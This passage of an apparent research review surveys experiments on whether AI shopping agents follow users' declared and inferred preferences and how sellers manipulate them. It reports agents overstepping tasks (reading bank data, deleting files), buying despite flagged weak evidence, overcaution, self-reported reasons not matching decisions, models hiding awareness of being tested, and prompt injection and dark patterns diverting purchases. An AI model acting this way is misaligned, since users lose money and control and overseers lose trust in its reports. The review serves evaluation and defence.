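Past choices have some advantages in lottery experiments that they wouldn't have in a shop. The new pairs of lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and two were old pairs with prizes ten times larger. An order history is messier, and the next product may be a kind the user has never bought. But shoes have more features than lotteries, so people may leave even more out when they describe what they want.

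The kind of preference probably matters too. Attitudes to risk are a matter of degree and hard to put in a sentence. "No leather" is a rule that takes two words to state, but a year of orders might never reveal it. It is reasonable to expect statements to convey rules better than choices do, and the reverse for trade-offs, but an experiment with lotteries can't test this.

The scoring also favors choices over written instructions, because Ellis and Huang judged both agents by what people went on to choose. If someone writes "never take the long shot" and then takes one, the agent that followed the prompt is marked wrong, even though it may have done what a person trying to be more careful would want. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that agents are harder to evaluate when people's words and actions differ, for example because of a bias toward immediate rewards.

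### Different instructions for the same goal

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave all participants the same goal, so it was clear what they wanted. Participants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one set of instructions as buyer and another as seller, and earned a bigger bonus if their agents captured more of the $4,000. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting.

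The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%, even though the agents couldn't see those characteristics. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

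Some of this variation must reflect bargaining skill, because a person can know exactly what they want and still not know how to get it from a car dealer. Even so, the experiment matters for investigating complaints, because a user who ends up with a bad deal may have had an agent that followed instructions faithfully.

### How long a declaration stays true

People also give different answers when asked the same question again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session appeared twice in that session and again in all the other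 sessions, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them.

People departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

These figures understate how often two declarations would conflict, because either one could be the unusual answer. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two answers differ with probability

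2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

For someone who gives their usual answer 94% of the time, the figure is 11%.

Some of this inconsistency is noise, and some is real change. To look for change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely on fewer features over time, which might reflect a settled view or just fatigue. Others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes of mind and ignore lapses of attention, but note that choices alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

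An expiry date on a declaration helps with changing preferences, because an old declaration is more likely to be out of date, but it doesn't help with noise, which affects a declaration from the moment the user makes it. The study lasted two weeks and concerned strangers' kidneys, so it can't be used to set an expiry date for shopping. But a Verifiable Intent mandate can let an agent act alone for up to 30 days, more than twice as long as the study ran. The difference between easy and hard comparisons may be more useful. A firm rule such as "no leather" can reasonably last until the user cancels it, while a close trade-off, such as how much extra to pay for free returns, is better settled near the time of purchase.

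Asking more often has its own problem if the agent always adopts the latest answer. The person who gives their usual answer 80% of the time would leave the agent with the wrong one 20% of the time. If the agent waited for the same new answer twice in a row before changing anything, a given pair of answers would mislead it only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of the time. The delay would be a nuisance for a user who really had changed their mind. A sensible compromise is to accept new restrictions at once and ask for confirmation only when the user loosens an old one.

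### Rules in advance and approval on the day

Permissions pose a similar problem, because users have to decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The user's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, required 11 of these actions. Nobody had asked for the other seven, which included reading the user's bank transactions and deleting an old timesheet.

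One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven extras, to the user. The third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
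|---|---|---|---|
| Extras blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extras. They blocked significantly fewer than the first group, but their difference from the second group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which postponed the decision. People usually agreed when the agent asked, and users had approved 133 of the 148 extras it carried out in this group.

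People with rules approved 67% of the extras they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second. Selection could explain part of the difference, because anyone who had written "never" saw no requests in that category. But if every extra blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, the approval rate is still 58% (133 of 230). Yan can't explain the rest of the difference. The actions had no real consequences, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers late, without random assignment.

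Yan calls all seven extras overreach because they went beyond the task, but users may have welcomed some of them. The agent asked 31 rule-writers whether it could call the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them said yes. It asked 23 whether it could read their private messages, and 17 said yes, but this is weaker evidence of what they wanted, because only 12 of 34 people in the first group allowed it.

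The rules were also very broad. "Never spend money" would have stopped the agent from booking the ride, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. Yan proposes that the software look for patterns in what a user approves and suggest narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one particular person.

### Does better prediction give an agent authority?

These experiments strongly support inferring people's preferences. An AI model predicted people better from their choices than from their words, and could describe their preferences more usefully than they did. People couldn't tell which method suited them, and when asked for rules, they mostly put off the decision. Requiring written declarations also favors people who are good at writing them. Permission can also be inferred. Shimizu and colleagues found that a simple model could learn which automatic purchases each person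 would permit, although what it learned did not transfer between clothes and hotels.

The usual reply is that predicting a person's choices accurately does not give an agent the authority to make them. An accountant may know which charities a client will support this year, but still needs permission to send the money. This reply holds when an agent would override something its user has settled. A declaration is also easier to correct. A user who gives up leather can change it with one sentence, whereas a model trained on order history needs new orders. If the agent places those orders, each leather item it buys becomes further evidence that the user likes leather.

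Measuring an agent's accuracy also depends on the user's authority to choose. Ellis and Huang arrived at the 74% figure by comparing the agent's predictions with choices that people made for themselves, which would be impossible if agents made all the choices.

The reply is weaker when the user hasn't declared a preference, as with the color of the shoes. When a user's request seems to be a mistake, as with the cheapest flight and its extremely long layover, an accurate prediction gives the agent a good reason to ask before buying.

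When a person's prompt and past choices conflict, which one an agent follows currently depends partly on the model. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both in cases where they pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49% of the time. Users who want their prompt to take priority therefore can't assume that it will.

A second reply is that the conflict is avoidable. An agent can show the user what it has inferred, and once the user approves it, the preference is declared. The success of Claude's prompts supports this by showing that a readable text can keep most of the accuracy of the choices it is based on. The lottery choices were also closer to declarations than an order history is, because participants knew that their 13 choices would go to an agent. They were instructing it by example, though the model still had to infer a general rule.

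What nobody tested is whether people would notice a wrong description of themselves. Ellis and Huang did not show participants the prompts that Claude wrote. Those prompts were more than six times as long as the participants' own, and people who can't tell which agent predicts them better may not be able to tell which description fits. Yan's results suggest that many would simply agree. Suppose users approve 95% of accurate descriptions and 67% of inaccurate ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that the description is accurate by only

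0.95 / 0.67 ≈ 1.4.

If users approved 20% of inaccurate descriptions, the figure would be almost 5. Approval makes the user responsible for the preference in both cases, but it is decent evidence that the agent understood them only in the second. A provider could find out which case applies by occasionally showing volunteers a deliberately wrong description and counting how many reject it.

Asking users to choose may be better than asking them to approve. The agent could ask whether the user would rather have the $85 pair that can't be returned or the $110 pair that can, instead of presenting a paragraph about their attitude to returns. Two hard choices gave Ellis and Huang's agent as much information as a whole prompt, and the user can't answer this question by clicking "yes" without reading it.

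## Tests of whether agents act on the preferences they are given

An agent can ignore a preference even when the user has stated it clearly. Researchers test for this by giving an agent a preference, changing one detail of the case and recording what the agent does. Results so far suggest that agents are very good at obeying numerical limits but much less reliable with tastes, trade-offs and exceptions.

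### Price limits and poor matches

As well as asking people which purchases they would allow, Shimizu and colleagues put sixteen AI models from four companies through the same scenarios. Each scenario was a card about one shopper and one product. It listed the shopper's history and request, how well the product matched their taste, the return policy, the stock, and the price relative to the shopper's limit. It also gave any product information about the shopper's main concern, such as fit. The base card was favorable on every point, and most of the others changed one factor and kept the rest. Ten clothing shoppers and five hotel guests, with 18 cards each, made

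15 × 18 = 270

cases for the fifteen human annotators to judge. The researchers also varied the user's standing instruction over five levels, from asking about any doubt to buying the best match without checking.

When the price was 20% above the shopper's limit, the models bought 0.4% of the time. Below the limit, the price made little difference. Under the three most permissive instructions, the models bought 91% to 99% of the time, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit.

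Taste had much less effect. The models bought products labeled as a poor match in 89% of cases. Some users would have accepted this, since 29% of the human judgments on these cases allowed an automatic purchase. The models were also offered only one product in each case, so the figure doesn't show that they would pick a poor match over a good one.

The models did worse when the product information didn't address the shopper's concern or when reviews conflicted on it. Under the most cautious instruction, they all declined to buy on this weak evidence, but under the most permissive one, they declined only 60% of the time for clothing. In 60% of the purchases on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting but bought anyway.

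The standing instruction clearly affected purchases on the base card, which rose from 34% with the most cautious wording to 97% with the most permissive. Models also react to wording changes that don't alter the meaning, so Shimizu and colleagues tested eight trivial edits, such as adding "Please". On weak evidence, the instruction's five levels moved purchases 3.8 times as much as these edits did. Any test of whether behavior depends on a declared preference needs a comparison like this, because otherwise a reaction to new wording can be mistaken for obedience to a new preference.

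To compare the models with people, Shimizu and colleagues ranked the possible actions as not buying, asking first and buying. With these numbered 0, 1 and 2, let a be the model's action and h the furthest action a person allowed. Then

overreach = average of max(0, a − h)

overcaution = average of max(0, h − a).

Overreach and overcaution need to be read together, because an agent that never buys has no overreach. Under the most permissive instruction, GPT-5-mini and three other models had overreach above 0.85 and overcaution of at most 0.12. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overreached least but were the most overcautious, at up to 0.61.

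### Giving an agent one person's rules

People disagree about which purchases need a check, so Shimizu and colleagues also gave each model a short list of rules for one annotator, such as confirming before buying a non-returnable item. A statistical model derived the rules from each annotator's judgments, and a fixed template turned them into text. Because the annotators did not write the rules themselves, the rules are inferred preferences until the person approves them.

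The table gives the share of cases in which a model bought automatically although the person had not allowed it.

| Model | Without the person's rules | With the person's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

Across all sixteen models, the range fell from 39–87% to 11–48%. Every model improved, so the rules changed what the models did, but some of the change may have come from the models becoming more cautious in general. With the rules, the models asked for confirmation in 32% of cases, up from 4%, and failed to make 36% of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15%. Shimizu and colleagues tested each model with the person's rules and with no rules. Testing it with somebody else's rules as well would show how much of the improvement came from following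 that particular person's rules.

The test cases were the ones that had produced the rules, so the result measures how well a model carries out rules, not how well those rules would fit the person's next purchase. A similar statistical method was correct on about 79% of cases not used to fit it, once it had 30 to 40 of a person's judgments. That is encouraging because most of the rules people wrote for themselves in Yan's experiment were "ask", and judging examples may be an easier way to set limits than writing rules.

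Shimizu and colleagues also tried a separate checker. Before each purchase, a cheaper model read the product information and the shopper's concern. If the information didn't settle the concern, the model replaced the purchase with a request for confirmation. Applied to the recorded decisions, the checker stopped every purchase that was based on weak evidence, while relying on the agents' own flags would have caught only 60% of them. Under the most permissive instruction, the checker asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking.

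The checker's task was easier than it would be on real product pages, because the researchers wrote the evidence to be either sufficient or not, and real pages are less clear. The checker also ignores taste by design, so it would not catch the poor matches.

The human judgments are the weakest part of the study. The annotators were role-playing, with no money at stake, and their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of them are authors of the paper and supplied 30% of the judgments, although removing their judgments left the main results unchanged. No annotator judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. These problems affect the figures for unauthorized purchases but not the findings about the price limit or the ignored warnings, which compare the models with the card and with their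 own reports.

### Trade-offs are harder than limits

An agent can obey a price limit by comparing two numbers, but many preferences are trade-offs, such as how much extra to pay for free returns. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a trade-off and describe the one they are using. The models were given medical cases in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

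Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. A false alarm costs F, a missed illness costs M and deferring costs D. The expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) × F

rule out: p × M

defer: D.

Suppose the probability of illness is p = 0.2, and the user sets a penalty of F = 1 for a false alarm, D = 0.5 for deferring and M = 5 for a missed illness. The expected penalties are then 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 1.0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the user lowers M to 2, the expected penalty for ruling the illness out falls to 0.4, and a model that follows the user's weights has to switch to that option.

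Yamin and colleagues asked each model for p and, separately, for a decision. They then calculated the weights that best explained its decisions and asked the model to report the weights it would use. The table shows how many of the model's decisions each set of weights matched.

| Model | Weights the model reported in general | Weights it reported for the specific case | Weights fitted to its decisions |
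|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The comparison favors the fitted weights, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these decisions. Even so, some of the self-reports were very poor. The weights reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a third of the decisions, which is worse than picking among the three options at random.

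When the prompt specified which weights to use, the models usually moved toward them but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each prompt would improve decisions if the model fully adopted the weights. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the weights the model had adopted, which suggests that incomplete adoption caused most of the shortfall.

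Telling the models the probability of illness also changed their weights, making them less inclined to defer. Intervention tests therefore can't assume that changing one input affects only one part of the decision.

All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The same test would work for shopping. In the running-shoe example, the returnable mesh pair costs $25 more than the final-sale pair. An agent should buy the cheaper pair for a user who values the right to return shoes at $10, and the mesh pair for a user who values it at $40. A tester could vary the prices to find the difference at which the agent switches from one pair to the other. If it switches at $15 regardless of what the user has declared, it is using its own weight instead of the user's.

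### When a request conflicts with a stored preference

An agent with a memory may have two user preferences about the same thing, one from the current request and one from a saved note. Ellis and Huang found that when a person's prompt conflicts with their past choices, models differ in which they follow. Later tests suggest that the outcome can depend on factors unrelated to the user.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two styles for naming fields in a file. In one experiment, one instruction came from the user and the other from a note labeled as saved in an earlier session. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether its reasoning mode was on. When they were in separate messages, the models followed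 the first one 23% to 63% of the time. Across all the pairs, at most 2.9% of replies that followed one of the instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

Testing such a model with the instructions in only one order can give a misleading result. Suppose the model follows the first instruction 85% of the time and the second otherwise, regardless of which came from the user. A tester who always puts the user's request first will report that the model obeys the user 85% of the time, while one who always puts it second will report 15%. Testing both orders would show that the difference comes from the order. The models tested were mostly small and the tasks were technical, so the percentages may not apply to the agents that companies sell to shoppers.

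Tests of leading models have mostly looked at a subtler conflict, in which a stored preference is still true but doesn't suit the occasion, as when a user who likes leather asks for a gift for a vegan friend. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but in the second their wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations when it picked from four ready-made replies. When it had to write its own answer, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

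When writing freely, the eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. Both answers were suitable in only 4% to 18% of pairs. Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which an answer offered two options without choosing, although that can be a sensible reply. The situations also only implied that the preference didn't apply, and an explicit instruction such as "not for me, and no leather" might well have worked better.

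A clearer instruction to the model can help. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models carry a user's casual style into formal messages, for example by putting emojis in financial advice. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 86% of cases by default and in 13% with a prompt designed to prevent it. With that prompt, it still applied preferences where they belonged 85% of the time, down from 89%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved less, from 61% to 41%. In Lu and colleagues' test, a stricter prompt reduced Claude Opus 5's mistakes with ready-made replies from 11.5% to 3.6%, but models writing freely still tended to apply the preference in both situations.

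### Where a stored preference came from

To put a user's declarations ahead of its own inferences, an agent has to know which of its notes are declarations and which are inferences. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 cases for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* in which an agent's memories of a user conflict and nothing settles the conflict. In 227 of them the sources disagree, for example because the user's own account differs from what their behavior suggests or from an official record. When given all the memories, five models were better at noticing the conflict than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question. When a memory system first had to extract the memories from long conversations, it often kept the topic but lost the context, date and source.

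If an agent's only record is the note "likes leather", it can't tell whether the user said so or an agent in an earlier session guessed it from two purchases. A signed mandate records where each of its constraints came from, but most of what an agent remembers will never be in a mandate.

Some stored preferences start as the agent's own suggestions. In an experiment in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant proposed an arrangement, such as registering the user for in-person sessions. Agents later acted on the proposed arrangement in 43% of cases when the user had explicitly accepted it, and in 31% when the user had never taken it up. Explicit acceptance therefore added only

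43 − 31 = 12

percentage points. One memory system, LangMem, recorded the proposal as a general preference of the user in 77% of the memories it kept, even when the user had not taken it up. An auditor who found such a note would need the original conversation to discover that the preference came from the agent.

Agents can also apply a genuine declaration too broadly. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models about everyday decisions, varying only what the assistant remembered about the user. The note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers missing critical information from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The note clearly influenced the models, so they would pass a test of dependence. But this is a failure of translation,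 because a user who asks for short answers is unlikely to mean that the assistant should drop safety warnings.

Inferred traits can also affect answers on unrelated topics. In another condition, the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms while asking about something like a dinner menu. The models recorded this in their notes in 78% to 100% of episodes. Four of the five then omitted critical information from answers on unrelated topics more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points, although part of that increase came from having had any earlier chat at all. The stated preference for short answers had a larger effect on every model, but that doesn't prove that models give declarations more weight, because a wish for brevity and a fear of numbers are different things. A fair comparison would need to store the same preference twice, once as the user's words and once as a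 guess.

One remedy is to withhold the user's profile at first. The models listed what the user had to know without seeing the profile, then wrote the answer. Four of the five restored more of the missing information this way than when they were simply told not to omit it.

*PersonaTrail* (2026) tests web agents that have to infer preferences from browsing history and then use them on live sites. For one memory system, 62% to 96% of the failures happened even though an evaluator had judged the remembered information adequate. In these cases the agents either didn't apply the information or failed to navigate the site, so better memory alone won't fix every failure.

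### The model's own preferences

The AI model inside an agent may favor some options whoever the user is, so its preferences can decide a purchase, as can the declaration, the order history and the seller's page. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured which entities five leading models preferred, using two methods that gave highly consistent results. In a simulated conversation with a user, all five models gave donation advice that matched their own preferences and refused more often when asked to recommend donations to entities they preferred less, although nobody had told them to act on these preferences.

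The effect on other work was weaker. On a set of reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the question involved an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks. That is reassuring about the quality of an agent's work, but choosing a product for someone is more like giving donation advice, where the effect was stronger.

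An agent's own preference can make it look obedient. Suppose an agent with no instructions and no order history buys mesh in 80 of 100 runs. When the user forbids leather, it buys mesh in 95. A tester who sees only the 95 will give the declaration most of the credit, when it accounts for

95 − 80 = 15

of those purchases. Asking for leather as well would show whether the declaration can overcome the model's preference. Swapping the brand names on otherwise identical products would reveal a preference for a brand in the same way.

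This kind of influence is hardest to notice when the user has left something open. One of Cahyono's test questions was whether a family with two young children should take a train or fly to Edinburgh. With the note about short answers in its memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recommended the train, citing the family's carbon footprint first. That may be good advice, but the benchmark includes such questions because the answer depends on the user's priorities. An agent that fills these gaps with its model's priorities breaks no instruction, and if millions of people use the same model, the same priorities fill the gaps for all of them.

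### Whether an agent's reasons are evidence

The tests above give little reason to trust an agent's explanation of why it bought something, although asking for one would take much less work than running the agent hundreds of times. Yamin and colleagues found that the weights models reported often didn't match their decisions. In Shimizu and colleagues' tests, many models correctly recorded that the evidence was weak and then bought the product, so an agent can make an accurate statement and still not act on it.

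Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, try to build a recommender whose reasons do matter. Suppose a user once praised some headphones for comfort and complained about the battery in a pair of earbuds. The system first writes short claims, such as "prefers comfort", and cites a review for each. It then chooses the next product using only those claims and the cited reviews, so the rest of the history can't influence the choice directly. Two tests check the links:

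- Hide the review about comfort. The system should become less likely to make the claim about comfort, and the drop should be larger than when a comparable review is hidden.
- Remove the claim about comfort but keep the reviews. If L is a comfortable headset's lead over the other products, the claim's influence is L(all claims) − L(all claims except comfort).

Hou and colleagues report that their system's claims have more influence on its recommendations, with no loss of accuracy. They train the system to do well on these two tests, so an auditor should also try changes it hasn't trained on. A low score doesn't prove that a claim is false, since another claim or the review itself may lead to the same recommendation. The same design could also work for declared preferences. An agent that sees only the user's declaration when it chooses the material can't be following the order history, and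 an auditor could confirm this by inspecting what the agent received.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act. An agent writing that it will ignore the "no leather" request because the user always buys leather is useful evidence of a failure. Reasoning that cites the request is weaker evidence of success, because the agent might have bought the same shoes without the request. A tester can check this by changing the request. If the written reasons change but the purchase doesn't, the reasons did not determine the purchase.

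Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Lindsey's team at Anthropic now concentrates on tools that read a model's internal activity directly.

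One tool turns a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe the numbers in words and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for every experiment in this section because an agent that recognizes a test may follow its user's preferences more carefully than it would in a real shop.

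In the shoe purchase, an agent that has both the user's request and past orders in front of it will probably represent both, so finding a preference inside the model doesn't show that it determined the purchase. To test that, an auditor would have to alter the internal activity that represents the preference and see whether the purchase changes, which is an intervention test inside the model. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tools also require access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial agents. An independent auditor would have to get that access from the provider or rely on the provider's account of what the tools found.

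## Experiments on manipulating agents and their users

An agent that follows its user's preferences on a neutral test page may still buy the wrong shoes when a seller tries to influence it. Experiments on manipulation therefore include a party with an interest in the outcome, either a seller who tries to change what the agent concludes about the products or an agent that tries to change what the user wants.

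### How labels, position and wording affect agents

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. An agent saw a page of eight similar products, such as staplers, and had to choose a good one for a shopper with no particular requirements. The experiment covered eight kinds of product, with 500 versions of the page for each. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels at random so that the labels were unrelated to quality.

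The table shows how each label changed the chance that an agent would buy a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Only X Remaining" | No clear effect | No clear effect | 7.3% |

These figures come from a standard statistical model of choice, in which a label multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4 and "Overall Pick", β is 1.06, so the new odds are

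(0.10 / 0.90) × e^1.06 = 0.32,

which is a chance of 24%. A seller who gained this label could raise the price by 65% to 138%, depending on the model, without losing sales.

Position also affected which products the agents chose. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row, so test results for one version may not apply to the next.

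The agents were much better at obeying explicit requests. When the shopper specified a budget, a color or a brand, the newest models almost never got it wrong. In the running-shoe example, a label probably couldn't make an agent choose a $150 pair when the limit was $120, but it could easily affect which pair the agent chose if two met the user's conditions.

Allouah and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. The new description had no significant effect in three-quarters of cases, but the average gain was 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the largest was 23.6. This shows that wording influences agents, but not that the wording was manipulative, since a better description may mention something a shopper would want to know.

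### Deceptive sellers and web pages

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested outright deception in a simulated market where agents acting for customers placed orders with agents acting for restaurants and contractors. Some businesses described themselves honestly, while others invented credentials or popularity, spread fear about competitors, or used prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

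Yet every model had a weakness that a seller could exploit without lying. In 60% to 100% of cases, agents chose the first offer they received, and they almost never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food, and a test for deception alone would not detect this.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) studied dark patterns, web designs that trick or pressure people into doing what the site's owner wants. They gave six agents tasks such as buying a bouquet for under $30, on 600 generated pages and 100 saved copies of real ones. They also recruited 200 people to do these tasks without warning them about the dark patterns. On the generated pages, the patterns worked on the agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. When the researchers removed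 the patterns, no agent took the unwanted action, and every agent completed almost all its tasks.

| Dark pattern | How often it worked on agents | How often it worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking in extra items or charges | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency, such as countdown clocks | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misleading wording or design | 47–66% | 23% |
| Claims about what other people do or like | 60–94% | 18% |
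| Obstacles to the choice the user wants | 86–100% | 44% |
| Apparently compulsory steps | 46–72% | 34% |

People were not much better than agents at spotting extra charges, but they were far better at ignoring claims about what others were buying. A signed mandate that listed the permitted items would help with the extra charges, but a spending cap alone would catch an unwanted extra only if the charge pushed the total over the limit.

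Differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with the resistance that Bansal and colleagues found in the stronger models. In the simulated market, an agent only had to disbelieve a claim, while many dark patterns also require it to notice something on the page and undo it. The percentages apply only to pages that contain a dark pattern, so they don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary shopping.

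Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. As the Qwen-2.5-VL model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the success of dark patterns rose from 38.5% to 73.7%. But the smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so in at least

100 − 11.7 − 38.5 = 49.8%

of its attempts it neither finished nor fell for the trick. Some of its apparent resistance was probably incompetence. The safer conclusion is that greater ability didn't protect the agents.

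Extra reasoning can even make the problem worse. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to buy a particular model before it was gone. With a small reasoning budget, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different model. With a larger budget, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a clue that the promoted model was worthwhile.

Warnings made dark patterns somewhat less effective. Describing the patterns in the agent's instructions reduced their success by an average of 12%, and adding a second model to point them out reduced it by 28.6%. All these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

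### Manipulation before the user signs

AP2 relies on signed limits to contain the damage from prompt injection. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi et al., 2026) attacked an early version of the protocol and found a gap in this defense. AP2 protects a mandate's contents after the user has signed, but it doesn't control how the agent chose those contents. A valid signature can therefore cover contents that someone else influenced. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion about version 0.2.

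Stored profiles could let such influence last beyond one purchase. In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) warn that agents will have to guard against user profiles that hostile product listings have altered. Their position paper includes no experiment, but the danger is plausible. One memory system described earlier saved an assistant's own suggestions as the user's preferences and could make a similar mistake with a seller's claims.

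A delayed intervention test would reveal manipulation that persists across sessions. A tester could show an agent a manipulative page in one session and an honest page in the next, then compare its purchase in the second session with that of a copy that had seen only honest pages. If the purchases consistently differed, the first page must have changed something the agent stored. A tester who examined only the second session would see honest pages and what looked like a genuine user preference.

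The company that operates an agent can also have a stake in what the agent recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their operator gently steered them toward it. These models were doing what the operator wanted, so they weren't deceived. The paper itself reports that users of twelve models could defeat sponsored recommendations with a short prompt. This is encouraging, but the prompt only protects users who suspect they need it and so think to use it.

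### Assistants that steer people toward sponsored products

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. That month, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, began the first of two experiments on what an AI assistant could do for advertisers. Across both experiments, they asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one from a large catalog, using either a search engine or one of five leading AI models. A fifth of the books were chosen at random to be "sponsored", so they were no better or worse on average than the rest.

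After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The table's last column shows the change in the share of participants who kept their book.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Accuracy at spotting promoted books | Change in people keeping their book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
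| Chat, with sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
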